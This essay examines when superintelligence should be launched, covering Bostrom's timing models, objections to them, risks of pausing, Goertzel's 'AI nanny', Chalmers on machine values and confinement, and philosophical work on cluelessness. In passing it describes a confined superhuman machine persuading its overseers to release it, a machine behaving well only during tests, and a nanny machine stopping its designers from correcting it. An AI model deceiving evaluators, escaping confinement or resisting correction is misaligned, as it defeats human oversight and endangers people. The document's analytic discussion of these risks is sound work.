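Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. If a 50 per cent risk falls by only 1 per cent of its level each year, waiting a year makes the launch half a percentage point safer but loses 1.2 points. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, it drops to about 1 per cent in under two years, and further waiting can reduce it very little. The longest waits come at rates in between. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the longest wait under the rule is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 8 per cent a year.

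In Bostrom's model, if the risk is 99 per cent and never falls, the best choice is never to launch. If a launch is inevitable, that choice isn't available, but people should still delay it for as long as they can.

The model assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent of people a year, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom mentions come to about 62 million a year, only 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people are still fairly young. It will rise as they age, but if it averaged 1 per cent over the relevant period, the same formula would give a wait of about 17 years instead of 9.4.

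### Impatience, better lives and the worse off

Bostrom then adds complications, and the table shows how they affect the best delay when the starting risk is 50 per cent. Each column keeps the changes from the columns to its left.

| Yearly progress on safety | Basic model | Future discounted at 3% a year | Life twice as good after success | Extra years worth less in a long life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
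| None | Launch now | Never | Launch now | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now | 1.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting the future means giving less weight to a year of life the further away it is. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life count for about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people already have count for about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, so the highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97 per cent to 44.

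If life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, people have more reason to hurry. But even if the new life were infinitely good, they would do better to wait whenever waiting improved their chance of reaching it. With 3 per cent discounting and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, they should never launch at a risk above about 34 per cent, however good the new life. Discounting can also have the opposite effect here and favour an earlier launch, because someone impatient for a much better life wants it to start soon.

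The last column reflects that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. For most people, the tenth century of life is worth less than the first. This makes them more cautious, though Bostrom's figures change less than one might expect.

Bostrom's model gives fairly stable results when safety improves by 10 per cent a year or more, but at slower rates they range from launching now to waiting longer than the longest human life. Nobody knows how high the risk is to begin with or how fast it is falling, and these are the main things people disagree about. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky might put the initial risk at 99 per cent and progress at 1 per cent a year. The optimal delay in the basic model would then be 35 years, so he could accept nearly everything in Bostrom's model and still campaign for a long halt.

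Like the old, people who are sick, poor or miserable have more reason to hurry. Many moral philosophers think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that, on that view, the launch should come sooner than the tables suggest.

The best length of delay depends on who counts as worse off. Perhaps people who reach 70 have had a full life, and the young have the most to lose. Bostrom admits that this view would lengthen the best delay considerably, but he thinks its appeal probably comes in large part from the illness and loneliness that old age now brings. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is decent evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't establish how much a 70-year-old's claim to another thousand years should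 weigh against a child's claim to reach 70.

### Fast, then slow

The risk probably won't fall at a steady rate. Bostrom expects researchers to learn most about safety just after they have a machine ready to launch, because they can then test it and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first three or four months, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that. A pause of 1.3 years at the right moment would then cut the risk roughly in half.

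He therefore recommends moving quickly until the machine exists and then pausing briefly before using it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same scenario, suppose the machine would normally be ready in 20 years and the risk today is 50 per cent. If people could choose the date freely, the best plan by his figures would be to build the machine at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 18.7 years ahead of schedule, with about a 26 per cent chance of killing everyone. Waiting the full 20 years and then pausing for 11 months would reduce that chance to about 10 per cent. Few people under 40 seem likely to choose the first plan, and this part of the paper depends heavily on the assumption that so many people will die while they wait.

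Bostrom also considers what to do if nobody knows how dangerous the machine is. He imagines tests that a machine fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Suppose a machine is equally likely to have a 5 per cent or an 80 per cent risk, which averages 42.5 per cent. If it passes one test, the chance that it is the safer kind rises from 50 to about 83 per cent, and the average risk falls to about 18 per cent. People should launch sooner if the machine keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, so it would be a mistake to fix a date in advance. Bostrom points out that this works only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

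### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper alarming. He has admired Bostrom for years as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, and he thinks it is out of character for him to consider only people alive today. He says this restriction also lets Bostrom deny responsibility for the paper's conclusions. Bostrom can say that they only follow from one point of view and aren't his recommendations, while policymakers take them as advice.

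Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. When readers raised similar objections in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as what he believes all things considered. He said it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that examining the parts separately helps when ethics is complicated. He added that his earlier papers had examined the impersonal view in the same way.

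That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the paper ends by recommending "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and that advice is only as good as the view it rests on. He had also planned to analyse the impersonal view but left it for later.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what else they want. Bostrom does discuss people who care about their grandchildren, but he thinks this roughly cancels out because younger people also care about their parents and grandparents. This leaves out anyone who, like Häggström, cares about people not yet born. Häggström thinks ordinary people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of being killed in 2030 in order to live to 1,000.

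He may be right, but he offers no evidence. In the discussion of the paper, one reader argued that most people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked plainly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another reader, arguing with Bostrom about how governments behave, said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. That distinction matters here too, because a person could give future generations a hundredth of the weight she gives her own and still be unwilling to gamble with all of them.

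Häggström's most important objection is about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step, though he doesn't require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. The surgery analogy obscures this problem because a heart patient decides for himself, and if the operation kills him, his children are still alive. Bostrom answers, correctly, that whoever decides about AI needs to know the odds, just as a patient does, but this leaves open who should decide.

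A different objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom explains that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out that, under the simple model, killing 97 per cent of people for certain would then be worthwhile if it let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people would otherwise have. Almost everyone would call this monstrous. Yet for anybody who cares even slightly about future generations, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is worse, because the 3 per cent who survive the killing could have children.

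Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant only to show when launching raises life expectancy, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing people in a lottery might differ morally from allowing technology to continue, and that the lottery would make the lives of the survivors and the dead very unequal.

The two cases do differ in inequality, since a gamble in which everyone shares the same fate is fairer. The appeal to "allowing" is weaker, because a company that launches a machine it believes has a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone does more than allow technology to continue. The objection also applies, though less dramatically, to the timing model. Its recommendation to stop waiting at a risk of 19 per cent depends on treating a 19 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 19 per cent of people.

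### Counting future generations

On an impersonal view, an individual's death during the wait is still bad, but whether humanity ever reaches a good future matters most. Waiting is dangerous mainly because another existential catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, might destroy that future first. Bostrom summarizes Binder's 2021 model of this kind, in which the rule is to launch when the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the yearly risk of such a catastrophe. If safety means the chance of a successful launch, this is the earlier stopping rule, except that the yearly risk of another existential catastrophe replaces the ordinary death rate and the term for deaths after the launch disappears.

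The next table applies this rule to a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, as before.

| Yearly chance of another existential catastrophe | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 years | 9% |
| 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 59 years | 0.09% |

If the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is 0.1 per cent, launching after 38 years gives humanity about a 95 per cent chance of a good outcome. Launching after 9.4 years, as the person-affecting model recommends, gives it about 81 per cent. Most of the disagreement between the two views about delay arises because the person-affecting model counts the people who would die during the wait, while the other counts only the risk to humanity as a whole. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reaches a similar conclusion without a formula, arguing that delay tends to lower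 the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined.

Not every utilitarian accepts this comparison. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* contrasts AI with an asteroid. An asteroid would kill everyone and prevent any future civilization, but machines that killed us might build one of their own. If half of the AI catastrophes ended with machines whose lives were as valuable as ours would have been, only the other half would be a total loss to a utilitarian. The effective starting risk would be 25 per cent, and the 38-year wait would shorten to about 31 years. This change is smaller than one might expect, and it relies on a generous guess about the machines.

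In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, as Bostrom summarizes it, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a utilitarian planner chooses how long to run it. The best duration depends very strongly on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life is now worth 6 units, and running the AI for a year carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. If each year of growth permanently adds 0.1 units, it is worth continuing until a year of life is worth 10 units, because 1 per cent of 10 is 0.1. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is about 33 per cent. Suppose instead that the first year of growth adds 0.1 units, but each later year adds a tenth less than the one before, since people are already richer. The planner should then stop after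 five years, at a total risk of about 5 per cent.

So a utilitarian might accept a one in three chance of extinction or refuse anything much above one in twenty, depending on how much a rich person gains from getting richer. Jones also found that the planner would accept much more risk if AI lowered death rates as well, so longer life is again the main reason to take the risk.

### How a pause can go wrong

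All these models treat the launch date as something a single person could set. As Bostrom acknowledges, nobody has that kind of control, and an attempt to delay the launch by nine years might delay it by two and make it more dangerous.

A pause might come too early. If people pause when the machines aren't yet dangerous and nothing happens, they may conclude that pausing was pointless and refuse to do it again when it would help. An early pause would also achieve less if Bostrom is right that safety research goes fastest once the machine exists. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by 70 per cent a year. A three-month pause then reduces it to about 15 per cent. If the risk falls by 5 per cent a year instead, the same pause reduces it by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

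A pause might also move the work somewhere worse. If governments exempt national security, research may shift from companies to armies, with more secrecy and more interest in weapons. If only some countries join, the rest will carry on, and even if all join, some may cheat.

A third danger is stored-up computing power, which Bostrom calls an overhang. Suppose a pause stops companies from training larger AI systems but doesn't stop anyone from making better chips or algorithms. If these improvements double what a given budget can achieve each year, the same budget can achieve 32 times as much after five years. When the pause ends, a company could jump straight to a system that would otherwise have come after many smaller steps. Nobody would have had the chance to learn from the systems in between, and the pause might have delayed superintelligence by much less than five years.

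The figure of 32 is probably too high for a real pause, because companies that couldn't train larger systems would buy fewer chips and run fewer experiments. Raising a limit on training gradually would also avoid the sudden jump. The overhang is therefore a good argument against stopping and restarting abruptly, but a weaker one against going slowly.

Finally, a temporary pause might become permanent. Officials who are neither very old nor very ill might always prefer to wait a little longer, and so might their successors. People who applied the stopping rule honestly would avoid this problem, because they would launch once the risk had fallen to a certain level, and that level is the same for each generation as long as death rates don't change. But political institutions don't usually follow such rules, and a worldwide ban strict enough to work would leave nowhere for the research to continue.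 The risk of a permanent pause is a serious drawback of delay for people who think the Singularity would be good. Anyone who claims the Singularity is inevitable is also claiming that no such ban could last.

The kind of pause Bostrom prefers avoids most of these problems. The leading company would use its advantage over its rivals to make its machine safer, and the pause would end by itself when they caught up. He says leads are now only a few months, so this could provide the three months that reduce a risk of 20 per cent to 15, but not the nine years of the worked example. For longer delays, he suggests that America and China might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

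His list of dangers is useful, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Several are also incompatible. A pause can't both collapse because everyone cheats and last forever because nobody can escape it. The list is a reason to design a pause carefully, but it doesn't show that having no pause would be safer.

### A machine to hold back the others

In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that humanity might delay the Singularity by building an "AI nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people and connected to surveillance systems and robots all over the world. It would prevent anyone from building a more powerful machine, or any other technology that could cause a catastrophe, until people understood the Singularity better. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. It would also have to hand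 over control to a more intelligent system within 200 years.

Goertzel's AI nanny would end the competition that makes the Singularity seem unavoidable to each company and government, because none of them could go ahead without its permission. Goertzel also wanted it to help abolish disease and involuntary death, which would make waiting less harmful. If it lowered the death rate to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch of superintelligence, then under his basic model it would be best to wait for as long as safety kept improving. Under his more complicated models, it would still be best to launch eventually, since people who discount the future and expect a much better life don't want to wait forever.

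But someone would first have to build the nanny, and it would need to be both safe and powerful enough to control every laboratory and army on Earth. Meeting both requirements is most of what makes superintelligence hard to build safely. The proposal makes sense only if a moderately superhuman machine that stays as it is would be much easier to make safe than one that keeps improving. It may be, since its designers would have to predict the behaviour of only one machine instead of a long line of successors. They would still have to get it right the first time, because a machine that could stop anyone from building a rival could also stop its designers from correcting a mistake. The companies and governments racing to build superintelligence would presumably race to build the nanny too, since whoever chose its goals would decide what everybody else could do for the next 200 years.

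## Whether an outcome that is hard to predict can be shaped on purpose

Anyone choosing the goals of Goertzel's AI nanny would need to know which goals would still serve people well two centuries later. People who accept that the Singularity is coming and hope to make it a good one have much the same problem. Even if its arrival is certain, people might influence the values of the first very capable machines, the order in which technologies arrive, and who controls them.

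### What people might shape

Chalmers bases his proposals about values on the idea that machines more intelligent than us will design their own successors. These machines may pass on their values, so the values of the first ones could determine what happens much later. He thinks the safest starting point would be simulated or enhanced human brains, which would keep roughly the values of the people they came from. Those values are imperfect, but we at least understand their imperfections.

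If another kind of machine comes first, its designers will have to choose its values. They could make it value the fulfilment of human wishes, but it might then fulfil them by changing what we wish for. They could make it value the same things we do, but they might then have to compete with it for those things. Leaving out a value would also be dangerous. Chalmers says that if a powerful machine valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, we couldn't expect to survive in the long run.

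Chalmers also suggests making the first machines strongly averse to building successors, so that people can study each generation before they allow the next. He would develop them inside a simulated world cut off from ours. A perfectly sealed world would be useless, because people have to observe a machine to learn anything from it. But a clever enough machine could use what they observe to persuade them to let it out. Vinge, who had a similar doubt, imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers and has years to devise helpful advice that will incidentally free him. Chalmers agrees that nobody could confine a superintelligence this way, but he thinks a simulated world would give people time to examine the early machines.

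Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for trying to influence the order of inventions by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect us from them. This should appeal to people who believe in inevitability, because the order matters even if every possible technology will arrive eventually. For example, a vaccine is more useful if it arrives before the disease.

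Many of today's AI models, for example, work through a problem in written steps that people can read. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord called this an extraordinary safety advantage that nobody had expected. He thinks research that made models more capable by making their reasoning unreadable could be among the most harmful ever done. Putting off that research until people had another way to check a machine's motives would change the order of two inventions without preventing either.

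A company, a government or a group of governments might control the first superhuman machines. Chalmers once asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether their government might try to prevent such machines. The consensus was that it wouldn't, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build them first.

### Two conditions

People can shape an outcome on purpose only if two conditions hold. What they do must make some kinds of outcome more probable than others, in a direction they can estimate, and the difference must last. Roughly:

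value of the act = (change in the probability of the better kind) × (how much better it is per year) × (expected number of years the difference lasts)

Without knowing whether the first number is positive or negative, nobody can tell whether the act does good or harm. The act also achieves little, even when it works, if the last number is tiny.

Neither condition requires anyone to predict details. An ordinary chess player facing a grandmaster can be almost certain that she will lose, though she can't foresee the moves. She also doesn't need to foresee them to raise her side's chances from almost nothing to about half, which she can do by persuading a second grandmaster to take her seat.

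She can be confident because she knows that grandmasters try to win. If her opponent secretly wanted to lose, or to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern, her forecast would have no basis. Her forecast, like the one about Deep Blue, depends on knowing the player's goal, which is a good reason to start with a machine's values, as Chalmers does.

### Vinge's wall

Vinge's strongest claim is that even rough predictions fail. He wrote that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future.

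Yet according to Fisher and Severini, he argued in 1983 that we could be surer of the Singularity's arrival than of the technical process that would produce it. He said that nobody could yet predict that process and that it was "not important". If he could foresee the event without knowing the process, people may also be able to foresee that a machine indifferent to them would be bad for them, without knowing exactly what it would do.

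Vinge later thought that much depends on how fast the Singularity happens. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* distinguishes a gradual "soft takeoff" from a "hard takeoff", which takes less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff, but thought a hard one would be more like an avalanche or an earthquake, and might be impossible to plan for rationally.

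People can prepare for earthquakes without knowing when they will happen. Nobody can predict Tokyo's next big earthquake or do much while the ground is shaking, yet engineers have made the city's buildings much less likely to collapse. In a hard takeoff, too, only what people had done beforehand would help. Unfortunately, the engineers learned from previous earthquakes, while people preparing for a Singularity have no earlier one to learn from.

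### Acts with endless consequences

The philosopher James Lenman raised a more general objection in 2000. It applies to nearly everything people do, including their attempts to shape the Singularity. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his argument in steps, which are roughly these:

1. Acts that affect who is born have vast consequences that nobody can trace.
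2. Many important acts affect who is born, and so do a great many trivial ones.
3. So the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the actual ones.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly.

Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false, because we can certainly tell that Hitler acted wrongly. But someone who wants to shape the Singularity is trying to bring about a particular result, so the first three steps are a problem for her whatever moral theory she holds.

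The philosopher Hilary Greaves describes how a trivial act can have such large effects. Suppose a man stops on his way home to help an old lady across the road. He slightly delays other people, who delay others in turn, until somebody conceives a child a few seconds later than they otherwise would have. A different sperm fertilizes the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is partly a result of the man's kindness.

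*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) rejects two easy replies: that an act's effects die away, and that its good and bad effects cancel out. The effects continue because each new generation contains more people who would not otherwise have existed. The good and bad effects partly cancel, but the remainder tends to grow. If 10,000 later effects are each as large as the original good deed, and each is equally likely to be good or bad, their total will typically be about 80 times as large as the deed.

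Greaves therefore accepts that the man can't be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping will turn out better than walking on, but she still thinks he has good reason to help. It is exactly as plausible that helping will lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century as that walking on will. Such possibilities affect the expected value of both options equally, so he can ignore them and consider only the effects he has some reason to expect. She calls this kind of ignorance *simple* cluelessness.

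Lenman doesn't accept this solution because it depends on the principle of indifference, under which we treat possibilities as equally probable if we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can lead to contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, you might give "red" a probability of a half, because the cover is either red or not. But if you list ten possible colours, "red" gets only a tenth. Greaves agrees that the principle needs restrictions, but points out that without some form of it we would have no way to interpret medical trials. That seems right, and the man's two stories about a dictator match each other far better than "red" matches "not red".

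A forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, also argues that high stakes we can't see don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. If Lenman's problem were the only one, trying to shape the Singularity would be no more hopeless than trying to do good in everyday ways, such as helping an old lady across the road.

### When there are reasons on both sides

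Greaves thinks cases of *complex* cluelessness are much harder. In these cases, we have some reason to think one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be better, some reason to think the other act's will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. The usual estimate of its benefit counts only the deaths it prevents among children under five. But saving children also affects the size of the population, both directly and because parents may have fewer children when more of them survive. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments don't match each other as the stories about the dictator do, so we can't assume they cancel out.

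Research on making AI safe is also a complex case. Suppose an engineer finds a better way to make machines follow instructions. Her method might prevent a disaster, but it might also make the machines more profitable and speed up the race to build better ones, or lead a careless company to believe its machine is safe when it isn't. She has reason to expect each effect but may have no good way to compare their sizes.

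*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves can't maintain her distinction between simple and complex cases, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks. This matters less for the engineer than for the man at the roadside, because the engineer's case is difficult wherever the line between simple and complex is drawn.

Greaves suggests that people in complex cases may need a set of probabilities for each outcome instead of a single figure. Suppose that by one reasonable estimate, publishing the engineer's method raises the chance of a good Singularity by 2 percentage points, and by another it lowers the chance by 1. One rule allows any act unless some alternative is better by every reasonable estimate, so the engineer may either publish her method or keep it to herself. A stricter rule allows an act only if no alternative is better by *any* reasonable estimate.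 That rule forbids both options, which can't be right, since she has to choose one of them.

The more lenient rule is therefore more plausible, but it gives the engineer no guidance. Greaves also considers the sceptical response that the engineer should settle on her own probabilities, like anyone else who has to act under uncertainty. She would then know what to do, but another engineer with the same evidence might settle on different probabilities and do the opposite.

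Some evidence comes from what has worked in the past. Burch-Brown argues in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people can follow strategies based on them even though they can't trace the effects of each act. For instance, testing dangerous machines before selling them has worked well in aviation and medicine. It is reasonable to expect testing to help with AI too, but not to be as sure of it, because a superhuman machine might behave well only during tests.

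### Outcomes nobody has thought of

So far, the engineer at least knows which effects to worry about. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, asks what she should do about effects that have never occurred to her, or that she can imagine only vaguely. In *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), he gives a summary of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

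1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, you need a reason to expect that an ideally informed version of you would judge its total consequences better.
2. If you understand the possible consequences only very roughly, you have no such reason.
3. Everyone understands the total consequences of every act only very roughly.
4. So nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any act to any other.

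"Impartial" here means counting everyone's interests, however distant in space or time. Judging the total consequences of preventing a machine takeover would include asking whether humans did better or worse with the galaxy than the machines would have.

Yudkowsky's change of mind about hurrying illustrates the problem. However carefully he weighed the considerations he already had, he would not have concluded that he should slow down until it occurred to him that a highly intelligent machine might not be benevolent. Good, who had thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, suspected by 1998 that "survival" should have been "extinction". DiGiovanni thinks people will probably discover more considerations that reverse their conclusions, because they have so often done so before.

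DiGiovanni replaces the single expected value of an act with a range. Suppose the engineer's project is worth between −5 and +8 units, depending on which reasonable assumptions she makes about what she doesn't know, and doing nothing is worth 0. He would say that the two options are incomparable, not equal. If they were equal, a bonus of 1 unit would make the project better. But the bonus only moves the range to between −4 and +9, which still includes 0, so the engineer still can't say which option is better.

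DiGiovanni argues that we can't ignore the effects we haven't thought of, because not knowing whether they are good or bad doesn't make the two equally likely. Discovering one of these effects should also change what we expect of the rest, so any balance wouldn't last.

*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* instead argues that people can sometimes learn indirectly what a better-informed judge would conclude, which is what the first premise concerns. A patient may have good reason to think a specialist would recommend an operation, even if he doesn't understand why. This is a fair point, but it helps only if there is some evidence of what the judge would say. Patients can rely on specialists because of their record of success, and no one has such a record at shaping Singularities.

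People never know all the possible consequences of changing jobs or moving house, so the argument also seems to imply, wrongly, that they are clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni replies that we understand how things work on an everyday scale and have often made similar choices successfully, whereas neither is true of the whole future of the universe.

His reply suggests a way to limit the damage. Someone who wants machines not to kill the people alive today doesn't need to know what happens to distant galaxies. Her aim covers decades instead of billions of years, and she can learn from how existing machines behave. DiGiovanni counts the development of superintelligence itself among the things we understand poorly, so his argument still applies to this aim, but much less strongly than to the aim of doing the most good for everyone who will ever live. He also says that reasons such as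 honesty and compassion still apply when impartial calculation fails, so a company can see that it shouldn't lie about its safety tests without working out all the long-term consequences.

### Effects that fade

Even if an act shifts the probabilities in the right direction, later events may undo it. The philosopher Christian Tarsney models this by assuming that each year brings some chance of an event that wipes out the difference the act has made. This is compatible with Greaves's point about ripples. The man's effect on the world keeps growing after he helps the old lady, but nobody can predict it. Tarsney is concerned with predictable effects, which may well shrink with time.

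Suppose a project raises the chance of a good Singularity by a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose also that a good Singularity is worth 1 unit a year more than a bad one, for up to a million years, but that each year there is some chance that a war, a revolution or a new technology permanently removes the difference between them.

| Yearly chance that the difference disappears | Years it lasts on average | Expected value of the project |
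|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.01 units |
| 1% | 100 | 0.1 units |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 unit |
| 0.001% | About 100,000 | About 100 units |
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000 units |

If spending the same money on something else now were certain to produce 0.5 units of value, the project would be better only if the yearly chance were below 0.2 per cent. The project's immediate effect is the same in every row, but its value varies by a factor of 100,000 depending on how long that effect lasts.

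Nobody knows which row is right, and a small chance of the last one can outweigh everything else. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the difference will disappear at 1 per cent a year, and a 1 per cent chance that it will never disappear. The project is then worth 0.001 × (0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000), or about 10 units, and nearly all of this comes from the 1 per cent chance. (It would be a mistake to average the two yearly rates first. That gives 0.99 per cent a year, and a value of only 0.1 units.)

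Tarsney found something similar on a larger scale. In his models, people who simply maximize expected value should mostly act to benefit the far future. But on some views of what the future will be like, this result depends on tiny probabilities of astronomically large benefits.

### Would the Singularity lock anything in?

People who hope to shape the Singularity often claim that the last row of the table is plausible. A *lock-in* is a state of affairs that resists change and lasts for a very long time. Human societies rarely produce one, because rulers die, their heirs disagree with them, or rivals overthrow them. But the American constitution has guaranteed every state an equal number of senators since the eighteenth century, and no state can lose this right without its consent. A machine that didn't age, could check copies of its goals for errors, and could defeat any rival might preserve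 its goals for far longer.

But the goals that people give to the first machines might be lost before they become permanent, and the last machine might then lock in values that no person chose. Chalmers warns that a crisis might force a machine to build a powerful successor too quickly to get the successor's values right. Suppose an intelligence explosion takes 49 generations, as in the example of steady 10 per cent gains. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing on its values intact, the original values have a 61 per cent chance of surviving all 49. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the chance of survival falls to 8 per cent.

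Lock-in also makes mistakes permanent. If the engineer's project does harm, and the harm lasts a million years, the table shows the size of the harm instead of the benefit. The prospect of lock-in is therefore a reason to take the outcome seriously, but it doesn't help anyone who can't tell whether a project does good or harm.

### Do all paths lead to the same place?

Trying to shape the Singularity would be pointless if it ended up the same whatever anybody did at the start. Land's theory of competition implies something like this, and so do some more optimistic theories.

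Chalmers considers an idea that goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If this is right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also make machines far more moral. They might then reject the values we had given them and adopt better ones. David Hume thought instead that a perfectly rational being could want anything at all. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain, and he notes that the dispute may have enormous practical consequences.

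In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) expect a different outcome, a diverse society of humans, machines and mixtures of the two, with loose coalitions instead of nation states. They think we can predict the direction of the future but not its details. They argue that two opposite forces lead to this society. While life is unstable, people will need a more flexible society to cope, and once technology has made everything abundant, people will choose such a society because they are free to.

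However, they say this depends on humanity avoiding the existential risks along the way. Their account therefore has at least two possible endings, and people might influence which one happens. It is also doubtful that abundance would have the effect they expect, since a single machine or government could keep control of all of it.

A person who isn't sure whether all paths lead to the same outcome still has a reason to try to shape it. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they do, the expected value of her efforts falls by a fifth, and they would be worthless only if she were nearly certain.

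### Acting on weak evidence

The simplest argument for trying is that even weak evidence can favour one act over another. If the engineer thinks her project has a 55 per cent chance of making a good Singularity one percentage point more likely, and a 45 per cent chance of making it one point less likely, the project raises the probability by a tenth of a point on average. That increase could be worth anything from almost nothing to 1,000 units, based on the table's figures.

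DiGiovanni would ask where the 55 per cent came from. If the engineer could just as reasonably have said 45, the average would be minus a tenth of a point, and her calculation would be no better than a guess. This is a good reply when she has no way to choose between the two figures, but sometimes she does. If ten experienced colleagues looked for flaws in the project and still thought it would help, she would have some reason for saying 55. She could also change the project to make her estimate less fragile, for example by withholding the parts that would be most useful to a careless company.

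Some people try to avoid guessing by keeping their options open. Suppose there are two ways to design a superintelligence, one worth 100 units and the other worth nothing, and nobody knows which is better. Committing to one now is worth 50 units on average. If waiting gives people an 80 per cent chance of finding out which is better, it is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 units, so they should wait if the delay itself loses less than 40 units. Chalmers's machines that are averse to building successors would keep options open in this way.

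The calculation assumes that whoever makes the final choice will want the better design. If people left the choice open and a dictator made it, they might regret not having locked in a tolerable design earlier. DiGiovanni also doubts that cautious strategies avoid unforeseen effects, because delaying a choice has them too. Still, a reversible mistake is usually better than a permanent one, and anyone who takes his argument seriously should expect to learn important things later and want to be able to act on them.

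Another approach is to look for acts that are good on most views. A reliable way to tell what a machine is aiming at would help both people who care only about the living and people who care about future generations, whether the Singularity came in five years or fifty. A reliable way to check that rivals are keeping an agreement would also be useful on many views. Ord complains that people declare such checks impossible after thinking about them for less than a day. He says that during the Cold War, America and the Soviet Union wanted to get rid of some of their bombers, and somebody eventually thought of sawing them in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. He suggests that the two sides in an AI agreement could destroy equal amounts of computing power.

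Such acts aren't completely safe. A government that could read a machine's goals might use the same technique to make the machine serve only the government. Inspectors who could find every large computer could help a tyrant as well as help enforce a treaty. An act that seems good on most views may also have been judged only against the views that people have thought of. But these acts depend on fewer guesses than a plan that works only if one detailed story about the future comes true.

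### Very small chances

A critic might object that all this reasoning relies on small probabilities of enormous benefits. Most people think it would be foolish to give up the certainty of saving one life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving two billion, but someone who always maximized expected value would do it, because the gamble saves two lives on average.

The objection is more serious for individuals than for humanity as a whole, because few people think that humanity's chance of affecting the outcome is as low as one in a billion. If 10,000 researchers together raise the chance of a good Singularity by one percentage point, each raises it by an average of one in a million. Like each bean that Glover's bandits took, that is a small fraction but not zero.

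This answer works only if there is good reason to believe the figure of one percentage point. Combining many small contributions doesn't help if somebody made up the total, and some estimates of what people can do for the next million years are almost as baseless. It is safer to rely on projects that would be worthwhile even if their effects lasted only a century.

### What the record of forecasts implies

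Past AI forecasts give some idea of how far to trust predictions about the Singularity. Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000, and it didn't. The period Vinge gave runs until 2030, so his prediction can't be judged yet, but he acknowledged in 1993 that enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. He also reported that experts at a 1992 workshop disagreed, possibly by a factor of ten million, about how far existing computers fell short of the human brain. One minority thought the largest were within a factor of a thousand, while another cited estimates that could put them as much as ten billion times short.

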